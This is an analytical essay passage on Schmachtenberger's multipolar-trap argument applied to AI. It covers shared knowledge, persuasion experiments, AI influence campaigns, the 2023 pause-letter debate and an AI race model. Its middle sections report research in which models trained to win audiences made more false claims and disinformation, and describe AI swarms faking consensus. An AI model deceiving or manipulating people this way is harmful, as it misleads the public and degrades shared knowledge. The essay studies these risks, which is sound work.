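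These forecasts can change within months. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario. By November, the AI Futures Project estimated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario. But the objection to the redesign does not depend on the earliest dates. A cultural change that began now and took 30 years would end in 2056, 16 years after Erdil's median.

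Defenders can reply that Erdil's median leaves an even chance of a later date, so some people should prepare for a slow arrival. They can also argue that AI will speed up cultural change, as the internet did. AI might help a town map everyone's concerns about a bridge in an afternoon. But armies and advertisers would have the same technology, and they already have the money and staff to use it.

A better reply is that people can build the redesign in stages. Schmachtenberger told Future Thinkers that partial versions would have to come before a complete one. A city can share cars, a council can map concerns before it drafts a plan, and two states can agree to inspections, all without abolishing property. These measures could help within a few years, although they would leave most rivalry in place. Schmachtenberger tends to dismiss partial reforms as only delaying collapse, but his own redesign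 needs that delay if advanced AI is likely to arrive before culture can change.

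## The sensemaking crisis and what AI does to shared knowledge

A council's map of local concerns and a weapons inspector's report are useful only if people broadly accept them. Schmachtenberger thinks societies are losing the ability to agree on facts at all. His argument runs as a chain:

1. Rivals gain by hoarding and distorting information.
2. Online platforms gain by holding people's attention, whether or not what holds it is true.
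3. So people lose a shared picture of the world.
4. Without one, they cannot agree on a way out of any trap.

If he is right, damage to shared knowledge makes every other multipolar trap harder to escape.

### Rivals and the information commons

A liar gets all the benefit of a lie, while everyone is left with less information they can rely on. Schmachtenberger therefore describes rivals as polluting an "information ecology", much as factories pollute a river. In Rebel Wisdom's *The War on Sensemaking* (2019), his best-known talk on the subject, he distinguished between what is truthful and what is true. A truthful person says what they believe, but the belief may still be false if it came from a polluted source. According to Conversational Leadership's *What can we trust?*, the talk's central message is that people cannot trust any information in the global digital system. That claim is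 too strong, because it would also apply to the talk itself, which Rebel Wisdom posted on YouTube.

The Consilience Project's *Challenges to Making Sense of the 21st Century* describes how this pollution leads overwhelmed people into "epistemic nihilism", a vague feeling that nobody can really know anything. They then treat every claim of truth as manipulation, and only the struggle for power remains. Another Consilience Project essay compares propaganda to nuclear weapons. It argues that an information arms race also ends in mutually assured destruction, in this case the total collapse of the "epistemic commons", the knowledge that a society shares.

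The nuclear comparison is misleading, and the ten tribes and their forest are a better one. Fear of immediate retaliation deters a nuclear attack, but a single lie does only a little damage, so liars have no such reason to stop. The destruction may not be mutual either, because a government that already controls its press has less to lose from public confusion than a democracy does.

Rivals also have reasons to expose one another's lies. In October 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council photographs of missile sites in Cuba that Soviet diplomats had refused to acknowledge. Newspapers win readers by exposing politicians' lies, and some investors make money by uncovering fraud. Whether rivalry spreads more truth or more falsehood depends largely on how easily outsiders can check claims.

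### Facebook and the sale of attention

Facebook sells advertising, so it earns more the longer people stay on the site. Schmachtenberger explained on Future Thinkers that it uses AI and split tests, which show different material to different users, to find out what keeps them there longest. One user may linger over photographs of friends enjoying themselves without her, and another over airbrushed models, even if neither enjoys looking at them. He compared this to the sale of cigarettes and soft drinks, where an addicted customer brings in the most money.

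He told Jamie Wheal on Neurohacker Collective's *Homegrown Humans* in 2022 that the same process shapes beliefs. No expert can read all the research in even one field, so software has to choose what people see. A feed that learns from clicks will favour posts that fit a reader's existing views, because people tend to skip unfamiliar words and ideas. It will also favour the most extreme examples of the other side.

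As evidence, he recalled a survey in which Trump supporters guessed that about half of Democrats were gay, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was under 6 per cent. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found a similar error in 2018, with Americans thinking on average that about a third of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual. But Democrats overestimated the figure too, so hostile feeds cannot be the whole explanation.

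Platforms may be in a trap of their own. Suppose two platforms have calm feeds and each gets 50 minutes of a user's day. If one switches to outrage, it gets 65 minutes and the other gets 35. If both switch, each gets 50 minutes again, but their users are angrier.

Experiments support only part of this account. During the 2020 American election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a feed that listed posts in chronological order. Over three months these users spent much less time on the platforms, as Schmachtenberger would expect. But they became no less polarized, and they saw more posts from untrustworthy sources.

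Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found a different result on X in 2024. For about ten days, they moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms up or down people's feeds. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. Both experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people in a country that otherwise stayed the same, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

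Platforms can also reward agreement. X attaches a correction to a post when users who usually disagree with one another rate the correction helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts fell by almost half once a correction appeared, although many corrections came too late to stop a post from spreading.

### What AI is supposed to add

Until recently, feeds selected from content that people had made. Schmachtenberger told Wheal that AI would also make the content, and that somebody had already faked recordings of his voice in conversation with Lex Fridman. He imagined a system that reads everything on a topic and writes a thousand words for a single reader, in the voice of whoever that reader finds most convincing, and Wheal suggested Jesus or the Buddha as examples.

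*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with fake crowds. The paper, whose 22 authors include Nick Bostrom, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm's agents could spend months in a knitting forum and a football forum, then appear to reach the same political opinion independently.

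People learn from what others think, so fake agreement can mislead them even when no single post is false. It also undermines the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's average guess to be better than most of its members' guesses. Suppose a thousand people estimate a number, and each is typically wrong by 10. If their mistakes are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average is wrong by only about 0.3. If everyone has also picked up the same error of 5 from one source, the average is wrong by about 5, and asking more people does not help. A widely used AI model could also give many people the same error, without anyone intending it.

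Propagandists may also be writing to get their text into AI training data. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects training text. The copying and low traffic are good evidence of the network's purpose, but they don't show how much the models absorb.

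### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou tested whether competition makes AI less honest in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people, all played by another model, compared two messages at a time, chose one and gave their reasons. El and Zou then trained each writer on the winning messages, and in one version on the reasons as well. Another model checked the results for harmful content. These are the rates for the version that included the reasons:

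| Share of messages containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in a post | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in a post | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

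Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The trained models also became more popular, winning up to 57.5 per cent of contests against their untrained versions.

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. In one example, a post gave 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article reported at least 78. Llama's posts became more accurate under the same training. The link between success and dishonesty is also weaker than the abstract implies, because the abstract's figures for sales and elections pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another. Qwen made more false claims about products after training but gained hardly any more customers.

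Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they did not have to buy anything. A seller who lies to paying customers faces returned goods, bad reviews and perhaps a lawsuit. These consequences give honesty some of the protection that repeated meetings give the ten tribes.

The experiment still illustrates how a trap could form. If every seller trains its model this way, each ends up with its old market share, but buyers read slightly more false claims.

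### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion on a much larger scale and with real people. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

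The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9. Talking to an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a short message written by one. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Giving the models information about participants, such as their age, politics and reasons for their views, never added more than 1 point, although Schmachtenberger and many others expected AI to persuade by tailoring its case to each person. Telling the models to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Telling them to appeal to a participant's moral values did worse than simply telling them to be persuasive.

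The accuracy of those facts lends more support to Schmachtenberger's wider worry. The most persuasive set-ups made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7 per cent of them were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16 per cent inaccurate. A participant therefore heard six or seven inaccurate claims from the most persuasive set-ups, compared with about one on average.

The inaccuracies seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. If inaccuracy is only a by-product, developers could in principle make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive. But competition may not push them to do so. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, and a considerably smaller share of its claims were accurate.

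The participants were paid volunteers, and few people may want to discuss pensions with a chatbot for nine minutes outside an experiment. They also heard only one side. In an election, rival parties could all use such models, and some of their effects would cancel out.

### Campaigns outside the laboratory

Before AI could write convincing text, influence campaigns often reached few people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite research on Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election, which found that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI removes some of the limits on such campaigns by making it cheap to write, translate and test messages. But in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running campaigns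 at scale. They expect teams of people using AI to do so first.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two such teams. Russian operators had set up a research centre for Latin America, led by an invented person named Mia Clark. The centre's local employees produced most of its material themselves, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

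The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. Their social media comments drew few likes or replies.

OpenAI rates the impact of campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5. Those are the first high ratings it has published. OpenAI says an earlier Russian campaign, built around a fake index of national "sovereignty", had reached relatively small audiences.

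These ratings are based on evidence such as published articles, fact-checks and official denials. Nobody has measured how many people changed their minds. AI does not seem to have been the main reason for the campaigns' success. OpenAI said they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The employees in Latin America and the editors who accepted the articles gave the operators credibility that a chatbot could not have provided.

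OpenAI can catch only people who use its own models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign that ran such a model on its own computers would have no account for anyone to ban.

### How many people see false news?

*We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, sets out three criticisms of the usual way of studying misinformation: claims are hard to sort into true and false, false news may be less common than people assume, and it may not cause the harm they blame on it.

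Strong evidence supports the second criticism. Nir Grinberg and colleagues followed more than 16,000 American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election and found that 1 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news sources. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up about 0.15 per cent of Americans' daily media diet. If most people see very little fake news, making it cheaper to produce will not change much unless someone also finds a way to get them to look at it.

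But false beliefs can spread widely without fake news sites. After the 2020 election, about three in ten Americans told pollsters that Joe Biden had won through fraud. Many had heard this from Donald Trump and well-known television hosts. This fits the first link in Schmachtenberger's chain, since politicians gained by distorting the facts, but platforms and AI have a smaller part in this example.

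A concentrated audience can also be influential. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that only 36 per cent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, and that radio remains the most widely used source of news in most of the continent. But the people online include journalists, officials and religious leaders, who pass on what they read to everyone else. By the time a false story reaches the radio, there may be no sign left that a machine wrote it.

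### AI that corrects false beliefs

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was no higher two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99 per cent of them true. In a 2025 follow-up, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the method worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

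These results count against epistemic nihilism, because they suggest that even committed believers respond to good evidence. They do not show that AI naturally favours the truth. In 2026 Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. It was about as effective at raising belief when told to argue for a theory as it was at lowering belief when told to argue against one. A correction afterwards reversed the increase in belief. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

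So the effect depends heavily on what a model's operators tell it to do. A rule requiring every political chatbot to be accurate would most handicap those arguing for falsehoods, and following it would not put any honest company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

AI may also help groups reach decisions, as Schmachtenberger hopes it will in a third attractor. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants in small groups wrote down their views on a divisive question, and an AI drafted a statement that all of them might accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But a group can agree on something false, and no participant stood to gain much by misleading the AI.

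### Was there an age of shared sensemaking?

If sensemaking is in crisis, people presumably once did it better. One of Schmachtenberger's examples is small tribes, whose members knew one another and could see the same events for themselves. He also told Wheal that America's founders thought democracy needed good public education and an independent press, and that an educated person in 1776 could understand most of the technical issues of the day.

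But the United States had no national system of public schools in 1776, and most adults could not vote. Political parties soon paid for many of the country's newspapers. In 1807 Thomas Jefferson, then president, complained that "nothing can now be believed which is seen in a newspaper" and called newspapers a "polluted vehicle". Schmachtenberger used the same metaphor more than two centuries later when he described a polluted information ecology.

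The decades after the Second World War are a better candidate. Most Americans got their news from the same few television networks, and in 1976 about 72 per cent told Gallup that they trusted the media, compared with 28 per cent in 2025. But widely shared beliefs can be wrong. In August 1964 Congress voted almost unanimously to let the president use force in Vietnam, partly because of an attack on American ships that almost certainly never happened.

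Schmachtenberger would accept this point. He told Wheal that he worries as much about people who accept an official story without question as about those who fall for conspiracy theories. His example was the early insistence that Covid could not have come from a laboratory, when nobody had ruled that out. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues likewise say that AI is arriving in a public sphere that was already under strain. The past therefore gives little reason to think society has lost a general ability to find the truth, though people agree less on whom to trust.

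### Do agreements need a shared picture of the world?

Rivals have escaped some traps while disagreeing about almost everything. In the mid-1980s, Soviet agents spread a false story that the American army had created AIDS. The United States and the Soviet Union still signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, because they needed to agree only on how many missiles there were. Earlier that year, governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

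A shared understanding of a problem is also not enough to solve it. Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, so nearly all of them formally accept the same science, but their countries still burn more fossil fuel than their own goals allow.

Shared facts may matter more for keeping an agreement than for reaching one. The United States has joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice, as power passed between parties whose voters disagree about how serious climate change is.

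AI threatens this narrower kind of shared knowledge too. A state that breaks a treaty can dismiss a genuine satellite photograph as a fake, and this excuse is more believable when AI makes fakes easy to make. Treaty partners can protect themselves by placing their own sensors at each other's sites and having the sensors sign their data with codes that are very hard to forge. This is a much smaller task than making everything people read online reliable.

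## How the argument entered the public debate on AI risk in 2023

Schmachtenberger had made most of these arguments to podcast listeners who already worried about the fate of civilization. In the spring of 2023, simpler versions reached technology executives, television viewers and the more than 30,000 people who signed an open letter. Some of the people who spread these versions knew him. They usually described AI development as a race that no company could safely leave on its own, and seldom mentioned his idea of a new civilization.

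OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, which gave many people a reason to speak up at the same time. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, told Hagens on The Great Simplification (2026) that he began to focus on AI in January 2023, after people inside the AI companies phoned him and Aza Raskin. Harris and Raskin had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit best known for criticising social media.

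### "The AI Dilemma"

On 9 March 2023 the two men addressed technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco, and they later put the recording online. Harris and Raskin (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gave three rules of technology:

1. A new technology brings new responsibilities. Nobody needed a legal right to privacy, for example, until cameras were mass-produced.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
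3. If the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy.

The last two rules describe a multipolar trap, since Harris and Raskin added that no single player could stop the race. They also took up the worry about shared knowledge, describing social media as humanity's first contact with AI, when companies racing for attention had unintentionally damaged journalism and elections. In the second contact, they expected companies to race for intimacy, each trying to make its chatbot the user's closest friend.

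Raskin even used Schmachtenberger's vocabulary. He said that anyone who treats addiction, disinformation and poor mental health as separate problems is playing whack-a-mole and will not reach the "generator functions". But he meant the contest for attention, which is much narrower than Schmachtenberger's rivalry multiplied by exponential technology. A law against selling attention might end that contest while leaving companies and states as competitive as before.

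The remedies were narrower too. Harris and Raskin wanted companies to slow the public release of AI models but not the research behind them. Developers would have to show that a model was safe, check who got access to it and pay for the damage if it leaked. Schmachtenberger also wants to shift the burden of proof to developers, but the other proposals would not change who owns what or how states compete.

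On China, they abandoned Schmachtenberger's argument altogether. He sees coherence as a way out of rivalry, but the talk presented it as a way to win. Harris said they wanted to make sure America did not lose, and that reckless releases would produce an "incoherent culture" in which democracy fails. He thought America could research as fast as possible and keep its lead, helped by limits on exports to China.

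The talk's most memorable claim was that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction because people fail to control AI. This overstated the evidence, which came from a 2022 survey. Fewer than a fifth of the researchers contacted responded, and fewer than 200 of them answered the relevant question, which covered the permanent loss of human power as well as extinction.

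On television, Harris had time to discuss little besides the race between AI companies. In *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences, tech experts warn*, a news report from that spring, he compared the launch of ChatGPT to a starting gun. Other companies concluded that they would lose to Microsoft unless they released their own models, and he said they could not release them that quickly and also get it right.

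### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, led by the physicist Max Tegmark as president. The letter described an "out-of-control race" and said the pause must be public, verifiable and binding on all key actors, and that governments should impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. It also called for longer-term measures, including new regulators, the tracking of large computing systems, independent audits and liability for harm.

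This is a sensible response to a multipolar trap, because a company that paused alone would fall behind and one that secretly broke a shared pause would get ahead. The letter did not mention Moloch, generator functions or a metacrisis, and it cited Bostrom, Russell and other researchers on AI but nobody from metacrisis circles. It also did not call on anyone to give up competition. It described an "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the benefits of the systems it already had.

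Several signatories had links to "The AI Dilemma". Harris and Raskin both signed, as did the director of *The Social Dilemma*, the 2020 documentary that made their case against social media. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, had introduced the San Francisco talk less than two weeks before the letter's date. Tom Gruber, who helped create the voice assistant Siri, was apparently in the audience. The event may have won the letter some support, but these people could have signed anyway. Schmachtenberger and Boeree do not appear in the Future of Life Institute's sample of prominent signatories, which is far from complete.

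The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and has gained only about 4,000 since. No major laboratory paused. Elon Musk, its most famous signatory, had registered a new AI company in Nevada on 9 March, which soon began competing with the other laboratories. Six months after the letter, Tegmark said executives had not stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom" (The Guardian, 2023).

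### Tegmark's Moloch

Tegmark had given a more colourful explanation in *Max Tegmark*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast released in April. He recorded it a few hours before the institute published the letter, according to *Summary*, a post about the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum. He called Moloch a "game theory monster" that sets people against one another until everybody loses, even though they can all see what it is doing.

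Tegmark most likely took the argument from Alexander, since he referred to *Meditations on Moloch* and the podcast's notes link to it. Tegmark kept the monster, Moloch, but left out Alexander's plan to defeat it with a superintelligence, which would have been hard to reconcile with a call to stop building stronger AI.

Some listeners arrived at that plan anyway. FinTech Futures' *Breaking Moloch*, a column by a marketing consultant who had enjoyed the interview, concludes that people may need artificial general intelligence to escape from Moloch. Alexander's ideas were by then reaching people who did not know they were his. The column illustrates the trap with fish farms that share a polluted lake, a story Alexander had told in his 2014 essay, but credits it to a blogger named Scott Morrison.

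The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse…*, objected to Tegmark's use of the demon Moloch. He complained that Tegmark avoided the subject of capitalism, sometimes using "Moloch" simply to mean competition between capitalist firms and at other times speaking as if it were a real force. The complaint is partly fair, because talk of a demon obscures company law, investors' demands and limited liability, which a parliament can change. But "capitalism" would be too narrow a replacement, because the Soviet Union, which was not capitalist, also raced to build nuclear weapons.

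### Boeree's long and short versions

Liv Boeree drew on both Alexander and Schmachtenberger. In 2022, well before the letter, she talked about Moloch for half an hour on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Liv Boeree*. She discussed it again on the Future of Life Institute's podcast on 16 March 2023, in *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023). Two weeks later, she launched her own Win-Win Podcast with Schmachtenberger as the first guest. Their conversation, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023), has had at least 265,987 views on YouTube.

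When Schmachtenberger took part himself, in a conversation with Liv Boeree, the discussion included most of his diagnosis. According to the online summary *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, they covered the metacrisis, capitalism as a misaligned superintelligence and the need for a third attractor. His proposals were more modest. He asked technologists to take arguments about risk seriously and called for international cooperation. In the chapter list for the conversation, *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, cooperation on AI takes up less than five minutes of more than an hour and a half.

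Seven weeks later, on Hagens's podcast, he argued that nobody could safely build general AI under capitalism or while states compete, a point the public campaign had left out.

Boeree gave her talk at a TED conference on AI in October, and the video appeared on 9 November. *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, Video Highlight's summary of the talk, reports that she blamed badly designed games for problems from beauty filters to plastic pollution, and said the cause lay deeper than capitalism. She then applied the idea to AI companies. A chief executive who trusts only her own team to build AI safely fears that a less careful team will win if she slows down, so she hurries too.

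Her solution was a "race to the top", in which companies compete over security and research on alignment. She thought regulation could help but that the companies' leaders had the most influence, and that they would need godlike wisdom to match their growing power, which is much the same as what Schmachtenberger says about the power of gods. She also suggested that getting AI right could help people escape Moloch's other traps, which is closer to Alexander's hope than to Schmachtenberger's redesign.

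In reply to Boeree's post about the talk, a researcher on AI alignment and game theory wrote that willing leaders might not be enough, because a company could fire them. How much a leader stands to lose by holding back matters more than willingness. If the loss is large, good intentions are not enough and somebody has to change the incentives. For example, if customers or insurers rewarded the safest company, its leaders would need less courage.

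In another interview, Boeree told the cardiologist Eric Topol that if powerful AI were easy to make safe, people should want more competition, because it would bring the benefits sooner (Topol, *Liv Boeree*). In her view, speed is dangerous only if developers are heading in the wrong direction. So she kept the idea of the multipolar trap but dropped Schmachtenberger's objection to rivalry itself.

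### Influence or coincidence?

Harris and Schmachtenberger knew each other by 2021, when Harris and Raskin hosted Schmachtenberger on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. Later that year, Harris and Schmachtenberger appeared together on *The Joe Rogan Experience*. These conversations are the clearest public record of Schmachtenberger's work with the center. It is unclear whether he helped prepare "The AI Dilemma". In *Tristan Harris and Liv Boeree talk game theory*, an onstage conversation from May 2023, the two speakers traced climate change, nuclear weapons and the AI race to the same bad incentives, which is close to the claim of a metacrisis.

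Raskin's use of "generator functions" is the strongest single piece of evidence for Schmachtenberger's influence, because few people outside Schmachtenberger's circle use the phrase in that sense. The idea of a race is weaker evidence, because Harris was already describing a "race to the bottom of the brain stem" among social media companies in a 2017 TED talk and may have influenced Schmachtenberger on that subject. Harris also called AI an arms race that strengthens every other arms race two months before Schmachtenberger told Hagens that AI accelerates every other risk, though either man could have had the idea first in private.

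The talk of godlike power may have other sources. The biologist E. O. Wilson said in 2009 that humanity had Palaeolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology, and Harris often quotes him.

Coincidence better explains the pause letter's resemblance to Schmachtenberger's argument. Safety researchers had published formal models of AI races a decade earlier, and in 2017 the Future of Life Institute's own Asilomar principles had asked developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The institute's president took the term "Moloch" from Alexander. The letter's content would probably have been the same if Schmachtenberger had never spoken about AI.

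Schmachtenberger's influence was therefore limited, and strongest on a few skilled communicators. They had practical reasons to leave out his call to redesign civilization. Campaigners for a six-month pause could make a definite request of a handful of companies, and both a billionaire and a critic of capitalism could sign a letter calling for one. They had no definite request to make for the redesign, because, as Schmachtenberger himself had said, nobody had yet adequately specified the new civilization.

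### The narrow path

His account of the two bad futures took longer to spread. In January 2024 Boeree asked Topol how to regulate dangerous knowledge without ending up in "tyranny or self-terminating chaos". Harris gave a TED talk on the same dilemma in April 2025. He warned that chaos follows if companies and governments let AI spread freely, because anyone can use it to fake evidence, hack computers or make a pathogen. If a few companies or states lock it down instead, they gain more wealth and power than anyone can check, which leads to dystopia. He called for a "narrow path" between the two, where power comes with matching responsibility.

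Harris's path closely resembles the third attractor, including in his remark that wisdom involves restraint. But an attractor is supposed to keep people from leaving, and a path does not. Harris dropped the claim that a good future could sustain itself, along with the changes to ownership and decision-making that were supposed to make this possible. His proposals included liability for AI products, protection for whistleblowers and limits on AI companions for children. An ordinary legislature could pass these, but it would have to keep defending them.

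The image also appears outside these circles. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that liberty survives only between a state that is too weak and one that is too strong. Acemoglu later signed the pause letter. AI policy campaigners published a plan called *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Boeree and the philosopher William MacAskill spoke of a narrow path on Metacast's *The Scouts* (2025).

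By 2026 Harris and Raskin had appeared in a feature film, *The AI Doc*. Raskin used the publicity to explain the race to build self-improving AI. On Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, he said that the first company to build it could in theory gain a runaway lead. On Making Sense's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026), Harris called for regulation and international coordination. In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he also asked for "self-improving governance", which is closer to Schmachtenberger's hope for institutions that keep learning. The wider critique of game theory also continues in longer formats. StationLM's *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?*, a summary of an episode of the center's podcast, lists nonviolent communication among the moves outside game theory.

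In 2025, the Future of Life Institute went beyond asking for a pause and called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. That statement has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 letter. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 describes a choice between AI that replaces people and AI that strengthens them but, like the 2025 statement, does not describe a civilization without rivalry.

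### Does talk of a race feed the race?

Calling AI development a race may encourage people to compete. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in 2018 that this language could make governments and companies less careful and less willing to cooperate. In the late 1950s, American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviets had only a handful, but the "missile gap" scare helped to justify a huge American build-up.

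Warnings about AI have had similar effects. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up general AI, partly because his work was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. When Harris and Raskin promised that America could keep its lead over China, they also accepted that the lead was worth keeping.

Tegmark replied that AI is a "suicide race", which nobody wins if the AI escapes control. Harris argued in 2025 that believing the race is inevitable helps make it inevitable. Both want people to see the danger and realize that they could stop racing.

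A small example shows why they need both. Two companies each get 5 if both pause. A company that pauses alone gets 0, and one that races gets 3 whatever the other does. Each should pause if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to pause. At first each puts the chance at 65 per cent, so both pause. A warning then persuades them that racing is more dangerous and worth only 2, so each should now pause if it thinks the chance that the other will pause is above 40 per cent. But if the warning also makes each company think its rival is more likely to race, and its estimate of that chance falls to 35 per cent, both race.

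Harris's favourite precedent is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. About 100 million Americans watched it, and Soviet television showed it in 1987, the year the superpowers signed a treaty to scrap a class of missiles. Harris and Raskin credited the film with helping both peoples understand their shared fate. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. But studies of viewers found only small changes in opinion, and the treaty also depended on inspectors.

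All this assumes that the racers would like to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he does not think AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. He hopes to make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. His employer is one of the racers, so he has an interest in the matter. But if some developers would hurry even without competitors, trust among the reluctant ones will not stop them, and an agreement would have to bind developers who do not want it.

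## Multipolar traps in AI alignment and governance

AI researchers have reached several of Schmachtenberger's conclusions by other methods, including mathematical models and experiments on AI agents. Most of this work is narrower than his and easier to test. In 2026, AI companies and governments began to find out whether rivals can leave a race they say they want to slow.

### Racing to the precipice

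*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the race to build powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

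A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. Teams do not care who wins when e is 0, but they dislike a rival's success as much as a disaster when e is 1.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. In equilibrium the two effects balance. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that value is 1 or more. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, while a slight cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

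The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. These are the results when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, so that the largest possible gap in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More information makes this race more dangerous, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If all capabilities are public, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. When the two are close, a careful leader would lose, so the leader drops most of its precautions. Teams that do not know the standings cannot tell when the race is close, so they cannot drop precautions in response.

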